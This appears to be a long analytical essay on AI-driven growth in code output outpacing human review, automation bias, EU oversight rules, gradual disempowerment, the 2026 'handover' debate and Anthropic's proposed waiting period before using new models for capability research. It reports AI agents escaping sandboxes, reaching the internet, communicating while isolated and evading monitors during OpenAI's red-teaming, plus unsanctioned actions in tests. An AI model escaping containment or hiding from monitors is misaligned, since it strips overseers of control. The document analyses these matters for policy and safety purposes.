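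In early 2025 the average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3. The figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months. By then AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests, according to the company's labels. The number of developers submitting work also rose, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to check, and the typical one had grown from 35 lines to 61.

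| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Review by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, people commented on 39 and did not review 11. It now handles about 310. People comment on roughly 65 of these, but the number they do not review has grown about ninefold, to roughly 99. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment doubled. People seem to have been unable to speed up careful reviewing.

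The share of pull requests that developers merged into the product fell from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. He and colleagues treat both as roughly stable, but they claim only to have found no sudden drop in code quality, not that quality held up. A high merge rate is weak evidence of quality if approval has become easier to get, and neither measure would reveal unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain.

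The researchers also do not credit AI with the whole doubling. Their main estimate, from comparing developers with their own past and with colleagues in the same month, was a 1.46-fold gain. Even that is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit, since it had many new projects and no limits on spending for AI tools. In its older code, the gain was about 12 per cent and could have been due to chance.

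### Ninety changes a day, then 188

Suppose a team can review 100 code changes a day and receives 90. Then developers start using AI, their output grows 2.09-fold, and the team receives 188 a day. If every change waits for an equally careful review, the backlog grows by 88 a day. After 20 working days, 1,760 changes are waiting, which would take the team nearly 18 days to review even if no more arrived.

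To avoid a backlog, the reviewers could cut the time they spend on each change by 47 per cent, for example from 30 minutes to 16. Or they could keep spending 30 minutes on each and let the other 88 changes through with no review or only a machine's review.

With the growth that He and colleagues observed, the team would receive 279 changes a day but could review only 150. To keep up, it would need nearly twice as many reviewers, or would have to cut the time spent on each change by 46 per cent. It would also get little warning. The team has enough spare capacity to absorb the first 11 per cent of growth, so a manager who looks at the queue during those months will see nothing wrong.

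The real company seems to have used every way of coping with the review load. AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging than similar ones by the same author in the same month. More approvals came without comment, and late in the period the company approved some changes automatically. That may be sensible for trivial changes, but the company's target counted merged pull requests regardless of who had checked them.

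### Other software projects

The evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, about the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it.

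The paper separately tracks "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Colleagues reviewed less than 30 per cent of their pull requests, or about 40 per cent in projects that stayed active throughout. But their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain all of the difference.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written by a person together with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. Newcomers' contributions of this kind even got less scrutiny than those of core members. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), by contrast, the typical project merges almost no code without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

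Both results could be true. If nine small projects each reviewed all ten of their changes and one huge project reviewed none of its 910, 91 per cent of all changes would go unreviewed, although the typical project reviewed everything. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* also found signs that projects choose what to skip. In projects that merge some work without review, 69 per cent of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 25 per cent of their bug fixes.

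Reviewers aren't always more lenient with agents' work. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared five agents with human authors. Projects merged the agents' pull requests faster on average, but pull requests from four of the agents drew more comments than the human ones. The agents' tasks may have been easier, which would explain both the faster merging and why He and colleagues found delays when they compared similar changes. Across these studies, human review is weakest where a few people direct many agents, and AI companies are moving toward that arrangement.

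### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

Review is worth doing only if the reviewer catches mistakes. The best overview of the earlier evidence is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, such as judging whether a review was fake, and the results were better when people created content with AI. Working together beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better.

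Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions on benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. An officer checks them all, corrects 40 per cent of the errors and wrongly overturns 2 per cent of the correct decisions. She fixes 40 errors and adds 18, so 78 remain. The agency then buys a better program that gets only 20 of 1,000 decisions wrong. If the officer checks just as well as before, she fixes 8 errors and adds about 20, so about 32 remain, about 12 more than if she had not checked at all.

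If automation bias leads her to approve everything instead, she adds no errors but leaves all 20 in place. Her average accuracy is then higher than when she reviews more diligently. Average accuracy alone is not enough to judge oversight, though, because some errors matter far more than others. An agency might accept a dozen extra small mistakes if the officer reliably caught the one decision that would leave a family homeless. The experiments in the meta-analysis mostly counted every error equally, and they tested older systems that were wrong more often than today's best.

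People also trust machines after being warned not to, according to *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a March 2026 column in The Straits Times. In an experiment at Volvo, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. The column also reports that two academics at Wharton business school call a stronger form of this trust "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts the AI's judgement as her own.

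Speed makes this worse. Amazon has reportedly told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, which sends the growing volume of work to the people with the least time. An eight-month study of a US technology company linked a surge in AI-assisted productivity to "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making", and tired reviewers are presumably more likely to approve changes.

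### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require the makers of high-risk systems, which include programs that assess benefit claims, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should "remain aware" of. For systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

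Under another article, the organisation using the system must choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority. So the benefits officer will get instructions, a course and a way to overrule the program, but not necessarily fewer files, because the Act sets no maximum caseload. It also sets no minimum share of errors that she has to catch. A regulator could reasonably argue that nobody oversees a system "effectively" at twenty seconds per file, but courts haven't tested this. Making overseers aware of a habit that persists after warnings also seems a weak remedy.

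Organisations could measure whether their reviewers work as a safeguard. Airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice them. An agency could add 50 decisions with known errors to the officer's queue each month. If she caught 20, it would know that she catches about 40 per cent of such errors. Without such a test, the agency has records of her approvals but doesn't know how reliable they are.

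If something goes wrong, those records can still make her responsible. In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". Just as the front of a car crumples to absorb a crash, a person in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little chance to prevent. A company that wants to use AI quickly may find such a person useful even if she never catches a mistake.

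Article 14 doesn't cover most programming, because writing business software isn't a high-risk use. The company that He and colleagues studied can decide for itself how much of its code people should read.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that decisions like this company's could together gradually reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that people might never regain it. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities and without any AI plotting against people.

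The argument about gradual disempowerment starts with why institutions serve people. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but institutions also need people as workers and customers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century. A coffee company has to please its customers and pay its staff, whatever its owners think of either. We easily overlook this dependence because no institution has ever been able to do without people.

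AI could remove the need for human workers. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to harder ones. But if AI can also do the harder ones, workers have no other tasks to move on to. Their wages fall, and companies have less reason to make what workers want, since workers can no longer pay for it.

Competition pushes companies in this direction even if their managers would rather keep people involved. A firm that reviews every change by hand and ships 100 a day may lose customers to one that ships 188. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers, which machines may eventually make faster and better than people. People would also stop training for work they expect AI to take over, and companies would then need AI to do it.

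Speaking only for himself in OpenAI's lecture *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball describes a possible future in which a company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital, and people only slow it down. The company's owners would then have a strong incentive to "take their hands off the wheel".

States have depended on people too, for taxes, soldiers and everyday cooperation. Like the historian Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence pushed rulers to educate people and give them a say. Suppose 80 of every 100 euros in a government's revenue come from people's wages and spending. A general strike would threaten most of its income. If AI companies paid those 80 euros instead, the same strike would threaten at most 20.

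Culture is the strangest of the three cases. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an idea that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems write, recommend and read most of what circulates, a harmful idea could spread without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved as an unstable character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could easily slip into the same character. Sydney did little harm, but the character spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

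Each loss weakens people's defences against the others. Normally a government can restrain companies, and voters can replace a government. But companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and a government that depends on their taxes has less reason to resist.

In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people could still live comfortably, perhaps on a state income, but they would have little say over what the economy is for. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. Extinction is the least well supported part of their argument, because it requires every government to stop protecting its people while they starve. Relative disempowerment is easier to imagine, and some people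 might not mind it.

### Would aligned AI or new laws prevent it?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control to AI systems even if each system reliably did what its users wanted. Suppose a bank asks its AI how to cut costs, and the AI correctly advises it to replace its loan officers. If every bank gets the same advice and follows it, thousands of people lose their income and some of their bargaining power, even though no AI has disobeyed anyone.

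However, loyal AI could also help the loan officers by finding them a lawyer or explaining a bill before parliament, and Amodei hopes it will help citizens find common ground. This would make it easier for people to organise, which they fail to do in the pessimistic argument. But the bank can probably afford better AI than its staff can, and even people with a brilliant AI negotiator need something to bargain with, so aligned AI protects them best while they still have votes, savings or work that somebody needs.

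Voters could also change the rules of competition. Governments have done this before, by banning child labour and limiting working hours. A law requiring human review would slow every domestic firm, so none would lose customers to a less careful domestic rival. Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies will use their wealth to influence politicians and the public. The law also may not apply to foreign rivals.

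Pensioners are a problem for their view. Most do little paid work, yet democratic governments work hard to protect their incomes because they vote. Norway stayed a democracy after oil began to pay for much of its budget. These examples suggest that political rights can survive when the economic need for people declines. But pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs, and Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil. There has not yet been a democracy in which almost nobody worked. Voters therefore have good reason to secure their rights while governments still depend on their work.

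People may not feel any urgency to vote against AI. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over most tasks, presumably because the few tasks people still do become more valuable. Wages then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, people would be earning more than ever shortly before they lost their bargaining power.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption looks doubtful, because AI companies need customers, and chip factories and power stations depend on a working society. Mass unemployment could undermine both. But it isn't much comfort if the process stops because the economy has broken down.

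The speed of the process is also uncertain. The software company took ten months to double its output, even with enthusiastic managers and an unlimited budget for AI tools, and it gained little in its older code. Hospitals and ministries will probably take much longer, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. That gives legislators time to act, if they treat a slow loss as a reason to act.

The argument is persuasive about incentives but much weaker as a forecast. Nobody has shown that AI has reduced people's influence over governments, and Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that it has. Early signs could include a lasting fall in workers' 60 per cent share of income or a growing share of public decisions that no official reads.

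### The "handover" debate of late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue openly about whether some of their colleagues wanted to hand society over to AI. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes a man who builds AI at a large company and expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He told her he didn't prefer this outcome but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Teslo says many people in San Francisco count this among the better outcomes. She had lived there for three weeks, so her account is better evidence that the view exists than that it is common.

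Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected it on 22 November. He was reacting to a claim that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for 167 years. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) treats the problem as solved, while Common Dreams describes the proof as unverified. Wang concluded that AI was now intelligent enough to surpass people in every field and lacked only practical know-how and experiments.

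Meta's AI chief found it hard to imagine people controlling "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He also called it lazy to treat superintelligence as inevitable and think only about making it safe. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote, and he wanted the whole industry to leave its "default path".

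Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with Wang's main point but noted that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it. Wang was more specific the next day. He said that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called on all AI companies to use most of their computing power for serving customers rather than for recursive self-improvement.

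Zuckerberg's proposal could slow the research race, but it does little about gradual disempowerment, which happens as customers buy AI to do people's work, such as when a bank buys an AI loan officer. If Meta moved its chips from research to serving customers, people might lose their place in the economy sooner.

In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in *Time* on 1 December, Will Marshall (2026) writes that the world is approaching a point where key decisions "could be transferred from humans to machines". This could happen gradually and unintentionally, through ordinary business decisions. At the software company, leaders set a target for output, and within ten months about a third of code changes went through without a human review.

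Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives outside Anthropic were pushing back against a view supposedly common inside it, that humanity should let superintelligent systems make some of its decisions. Dario Amodei denied favouring such a handover. In his reply, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces, he says the case against autocracy applies "word for word" to government by AI, even if AI would govern more efficiently.

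He also separates AI that runs the world from AI that does a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. This distinction is useful, because people can take a driverless taxi without giving up their freedom. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when AI does nearly all such tasks, which makes the two harder to distinguish. Amodei partly accepts this concern, since he would slow or even stop some uses of AI to give workers time to adapt.

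Almost everyone in this debate who runs an AI company says people should stay in charge. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that none of them has a workable plan for this. He thinks the only real alternative is not to build superintelligent AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who also wants people to keep control, hopes they can use trustworthy AI to monitor other AI and keep it below a dangerous level. Mowshowitz notes that even this would require a cap on how fast AI improves, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

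## Anthropic's waiting period before a new model may help build the next

On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a way to limit how fast AI improves. A developer that had just trained a more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic would start with a wait of 14 days, and Amodei wanted Congress to require 60 to 90 days from every leading developer. He made the proposal in the second of two essays, after explaining in the first why he now wanted a slowdown.

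### Why Amodei changed his mind

In 2023 Musk, Bengio and others signed an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Amodei and Altman did not sign. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, that he still thinks a pause made little sense then, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can study. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent it on alignment.

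AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face persuaded him. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democracies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An agreement among companies is legally harder, because competition law may forbid rivals from slowing down together, as the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa notes in its summary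 of the essay.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to go public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the offering. Karpf argues that every proposal in the essay would benefit Anthropic, for instance by making rivals adopt tests that it already runs, and that Anthropic could revise any that got in its way. He also expects companies to capture their outside monitors unless a government enforces the arrangement, citing Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron.

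A rule can benefit Anthropic and still be a good one. Karpf's point about revision is more damaging, because Anthropic can drop a voluntary promise whenever it wants. He wrote before the November essay, in which Amodei asks for a law.

### Five principles for a law

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He wants legislation to include five things, which Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, describes in more detail:

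1. Developers would assess a frontier model's risks before they train it or use it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A speed limit, in the form of a waiting period, would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

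The main check in Amodei's June proposal came at release. The November version also covers training and internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began. He wants states to remain free to go further than the federal law, and he doesn't want compliance alone to shield companies from liability for harm.

Zvi Mowshowitz supports both of those conditions but doubts that the tests would constrain developers. He notes that the major companies already test their models before release and bring in outsiders, and he says Amodei should explain how a bad result would stop anyone. He also thinks any developer that wanted to could game the risk reports. As evidence, he says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 and keeps another "for real". A waiting period is harder to satisfy with paperwork because anyone can count the days, if they know when it starts and what it prohibits.

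### What the company may not do during the wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities" before using that model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Amodei calls this an experiment and a "first small step". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes this passage next to the one about the law. The two passages differ in other wording as well as in the number of days.

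| | Anthropic's own rule | Proposed law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" |
| Models covered | Any that advance the frontier | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Forbidden use | Research aimed at making future models more capable | Enhancing the capabilities of future frontier models |
| Who could lengthen it | Anthropic | A "qualified agency", substantially |

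Anthropic exempts security, alignment and safety work from the waiting period once it has cleared the model for internal use, according to Mathur. Its safety researchers could therefore use a new model up to two weeks before colleagues who want to use it to build a better one.

Amodei admits that using AI to improve AI covers a broad range of activities. At one end, companies have for years had models speed up the mathematics on their chips and write code that filters training data. Full recursive self-improvement is at the other. He wants to draw a line somewhere in between, and a waiting period requires people to decide which uses it covers.

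Suppose that on the third day an engineer asks the new model to fix a fault in the company's computers, and the repair makes every later training run 2 per cent faster. Anthropic's wording seems to allow this, because she was only fixing a fault. The wording proposed for the law seems to put more weight on the effect, and the model did help to improve its successors. The exemption has a similar problem. Anthropic's agents were doing safety research when they studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, but a better way of training strong models could also make them more capable.

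A company could also let its researchers use an unfinished version of a model before the 14-day wait begins. Under the proposed law, it could train five slightly better models in a row and claim that none was "significantly" more capable than the last.

These problems leave gaps in the rule, but it is still useful. Tax authorities have to distinguish repairing a building from improving it, and the system works even though accountants argue about the difficult cases. Tax authorities can also inspect the building, and evaluators inside an AI company would similarly need to see what staff had asked the new model to do.

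### How much a wait slows progress

Suppose a company needs T days of work to get from one generation of models to the next, and the rule adds a wait of W days. Each generation then takes T + W days, so progress runs at

T / (T + W)

of its former speed. The table uses 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, for the legal wait.

| Days of work per generation | Speed lost with a 14-day wait | Speed lost with a 75-day wait |
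|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10% | 38% |
| 60 | 19% | 56% |
| 20 | 41% | 79% |

A wait of the same length slows development proportionally more when each generation takes less time to build, so the rule has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Even if a model could build its successor in an afternoon, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 75-day wait fewer than five.

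This matters most for a runaway loop like the earlier example, in which doublings of AI software start at 12 months and shorten by a fifth each time. Without a wait, the company could in theory complete infinitely many doublings by month 60. If each doubling needs a new model and the company has to wait before using it, it completes eleven doublings by then with a 14-day wait and six with a 75-day wait.

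Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, an average of one update about every 77 days. If each update counted as a generation, a 14-day wait would slow the company by 15 per cent and a 75-day wait by about half. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so the 75-day wait would return the company roughly to its old pace. But an update is usually a smaller step than a new generation, and the same wait would slow the company less if the steps were larger.

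### Older models keep working

Researchers would keep working with the previous model during the two-week wait, so the formula overstates the delay by counting the whole wait as lost time. If they work at a fraction f of the speed they could reach with the new model, they lose only (1 − f) × W days, and progress runs at T / (T + (1 − f)W) of its unrestricted speed.

If the older model is 80 per cent as useful and a generation takes 120 days, the 14-day wait slows development by about 2 per cent instead of 10, and the 75-day wait by 11 per cent instead of 38. If the older model is only 20 per cent as useful, the 75-day wait still slows development by 33 per cent. The rule therefore slows development most when a new model is much better at research than the last one, which is also when people have most reason to study it before using it.

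In a very fast loop, researchers could finish the next generation before the wait ended. If a generation would take 20 days with the newest model, it would take 25 days with an older model that is 80 per cent as useful, so even a 75-day wait would at first slow research by only a fifth. The company would accumulate newer models that it could not yet use for research. As these improved on the permitted model, its relative usefulness, f, would fall and the wait would slow research more.

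The calculation also assumes that model generations don't overlap. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic's share prospectus described a continuous, overlapping release schedule as essential to staying at the frontier. If the next model is already in pretraining, the chips may be busy for much of the wait anyway. Nobody outside the companies knows T or f well, so the percentages show how the rule would behave under different conditions. The real effect is probably smaller than the simple formula gives.

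### Is it too little?

Häggström thinks 14 days is so inadequate that he can hardly find words for it. After the September essay, he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought the only safe thing was to stop the car, and he took Amodei to be proposing a speed of about 50. After the second essay, he revised that figure to 85. The simple formula, assuming 120 days per generation, gives a speed of about 81 with a 14-day wait and about 55 with a 75-day wait. His first figure is therefore close to what the law would do, and his second slightly understates the slowdown from what Anthropic is doing now.

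He also calculates how much time the rule would add. If AI is six generations away from the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, six waits of 14 days add only 84 days, even if nobody makes any progress during them. Six is his own guess, and he suspects it is too high. The result is awkward for Amodei, who wrote in September that an extra year or two would make a great difference. Amodei's proposed law would add between 360 and 540 days over the same six generations, which is at the lower end of that range.

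Amodei would presumably reply that the 14 days are a start, and Anthropic says it may lengthen the wait over time. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he argues that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

Mowshowitz disagrees with the strategy behind both numbers. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good practices and rivals copy them to attract the same staff and customers. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but considers even the best practices "woefully inadequate". Anthropic also has to race toward superintelligence to keep its influence, which makes the others race too. He complains that Amodei says companies can build AI safely but doesn't explain why, or how he would notice if he was wrong. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite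 pause if every relevant developer took part. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states gives him no reason to oppose such a pause, since those states would observe it too.

### What evaluators could do in 14 days

The wait is meant to give people time to study a new model before it helps to build another. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine both finished models and the way companies train them. Much of the testing fits easily into two weeks. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Freedom Bunker. If a model misbehaves that often, 35 runs give evaluators about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, they need about 3,000 runs for the same chance. They can run most of these at the same time, so the number of tests need not delay them.

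Working out why a model misbehaved takes longer. Outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI looking into the Hugging Face attack, and METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Evaluators could complete a six-day investigation within Anthropic's 14 days, but probably not a full one. The legal wait would leave time for many more investigations, including some repeat tests after the company had tried to fix a problem.

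A fixed wait also ends on schedule, even if evaluators still have concerns. In Anthropic's experiment, only the company can extend it. Under the proposed law, an agency could lengthen the wait, and regulators could separately block a model because of its test results. Without those powers, an evaluator who found something worrying on day 13 would have one day left to persuade the company.

The risk of regulatory capture also arises here. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, wrote that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office." He expects large companies with many lawyers to write the rules and shut out newcomers.

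The waiting period is poorly suited to shutting out newcomers, because it applies only to companies that push the frontier forward. A start-up several months behind could use its newest model whenever it liked. I worry more about the agency's discretion. An official who could add months to one company's wait could give its rival the lead, so both companies would have reason to lobby. Congress could reduce the danger by capping extensions, requiring the agency to publish its reasons and letting companies appeal. Leaving states and courts their own powers, as Amodei wants, would also help, because a captured federal agency would not have the final say.

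### Rivals and China

Anthropic could adopt the longer wait now, without a law requiring it. Häggström thinks it should, because anyone on course to destroy the world ought to take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. His side of a current debate is known as SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

The argument against Anthropic waiting alone is that rivals would overtake it. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two waits of 75 days would delay Anthropic by up to five months, probably its whole lead, and the most capable models would come from companies that don't wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had already spoken of "early signs of recursive self-improvement" there. This argument assumes that a rival would be at least as careless with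 the lead as Anthropic, and Anthropic is hardly a neutral judge of that. But it explains why Amodei would offer to wait 14 days alone and ask everyone to wait 75.

A law would solve this problem among American companies, but not between them and Chinese companies. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. If the wait slowed American companies by 38 per cent, and Chinese companies advanced as fast as American ones would have without it, a six-month lead would last about 16 months and a 12-month lead about 31. If a model generation took only 20 days, the wait would slow American companies more, and a six-month lead would last less than eight months.

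These assumptions are unfavorable to the proposal. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leading American companies did, and Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports to hold them back further. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. But Freedom Bunker cites an index on which Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November. One index is weak evidence, especially since American companies have stronger models they haven't released. If it is accurate for released models, American companies could keep up a long waiting period for less time than Amodei suggests without losing their lead, unless talks with China lead to a similar limit there.

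President Trump had dismissed the September essay with the words "whoever wins AI, wins". His adviser David Sacks argued that if Amodei believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. This would be a good argument for closing Anthropic, but it is irrelevant to whether everyone should wait.

### The pauses companies have already made

In June, when Anthropic raised the idea of a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think it was a genuine call to slow down. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back planned work.

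| Measure | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Safer research environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Repairs after tests by AI agents |
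| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Its researchers' safety concerns | Public release | Open-ended | Fewer unauthorised actions for its level of ability |
| Anthropic, pretraining | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with security and alignment |
| Anthropic, releases | Weak detection of misuse | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better misuse classifiers |

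Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the August pause to harden its research environments and have people attack them. OpenAI then resumed smaller training runs but kept the largest on hold until 28 August, a date given in its own *Path to Astra*. "We temporarily slowed the pace of scaling," the company wrote in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Work on other models continued and used most of the computing power freed by the restrictions on Astra.

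The September pause was shorter but broader. A research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with each other when they were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI says it found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. It made repairs and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause ended about two months before Amodei's second essay.

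This is good evidence for his claim that developers can now use extra time. In 11 days, OpenAI found holes that it had missed while training at full speed, including a flaw in Brotli, a compression tool that many other companies use. Less encouragingly, these holes still existed a month after the August pause, which was meant to close such holes.

OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, saying that it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Unlike a waiting period, halting a release doesn't by itself stop the company from using the model in research, though it does protect customers and the public from the model. During a waiting period, a company could sell a new model as long as it didn't use that model in research on the next one.

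Anthropic delayed an earlier stage than OpenAI did. Delaying pretraining postpones everything built on the new model, and six weeks is three times as long as the company's 14-day waiting period. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race this close. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, is moving more than 100 others, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. It kept selling its existing models, and had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before the essay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company is under pressure to meet Wall Street's expectations.

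One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the delay as moral restraint. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its late-October prospectus, before the essay appeared, and said the reason was to better protect the model's weights from theft. Misleading investors in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so this reason is more credible than it would be in a blog post alone. But outsiders can't tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have lost anyway.

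In all these cases the company decided for itself when it had done enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on 30 November, says that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity, which no developer may pass without showing that its safeguards are sufficient. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

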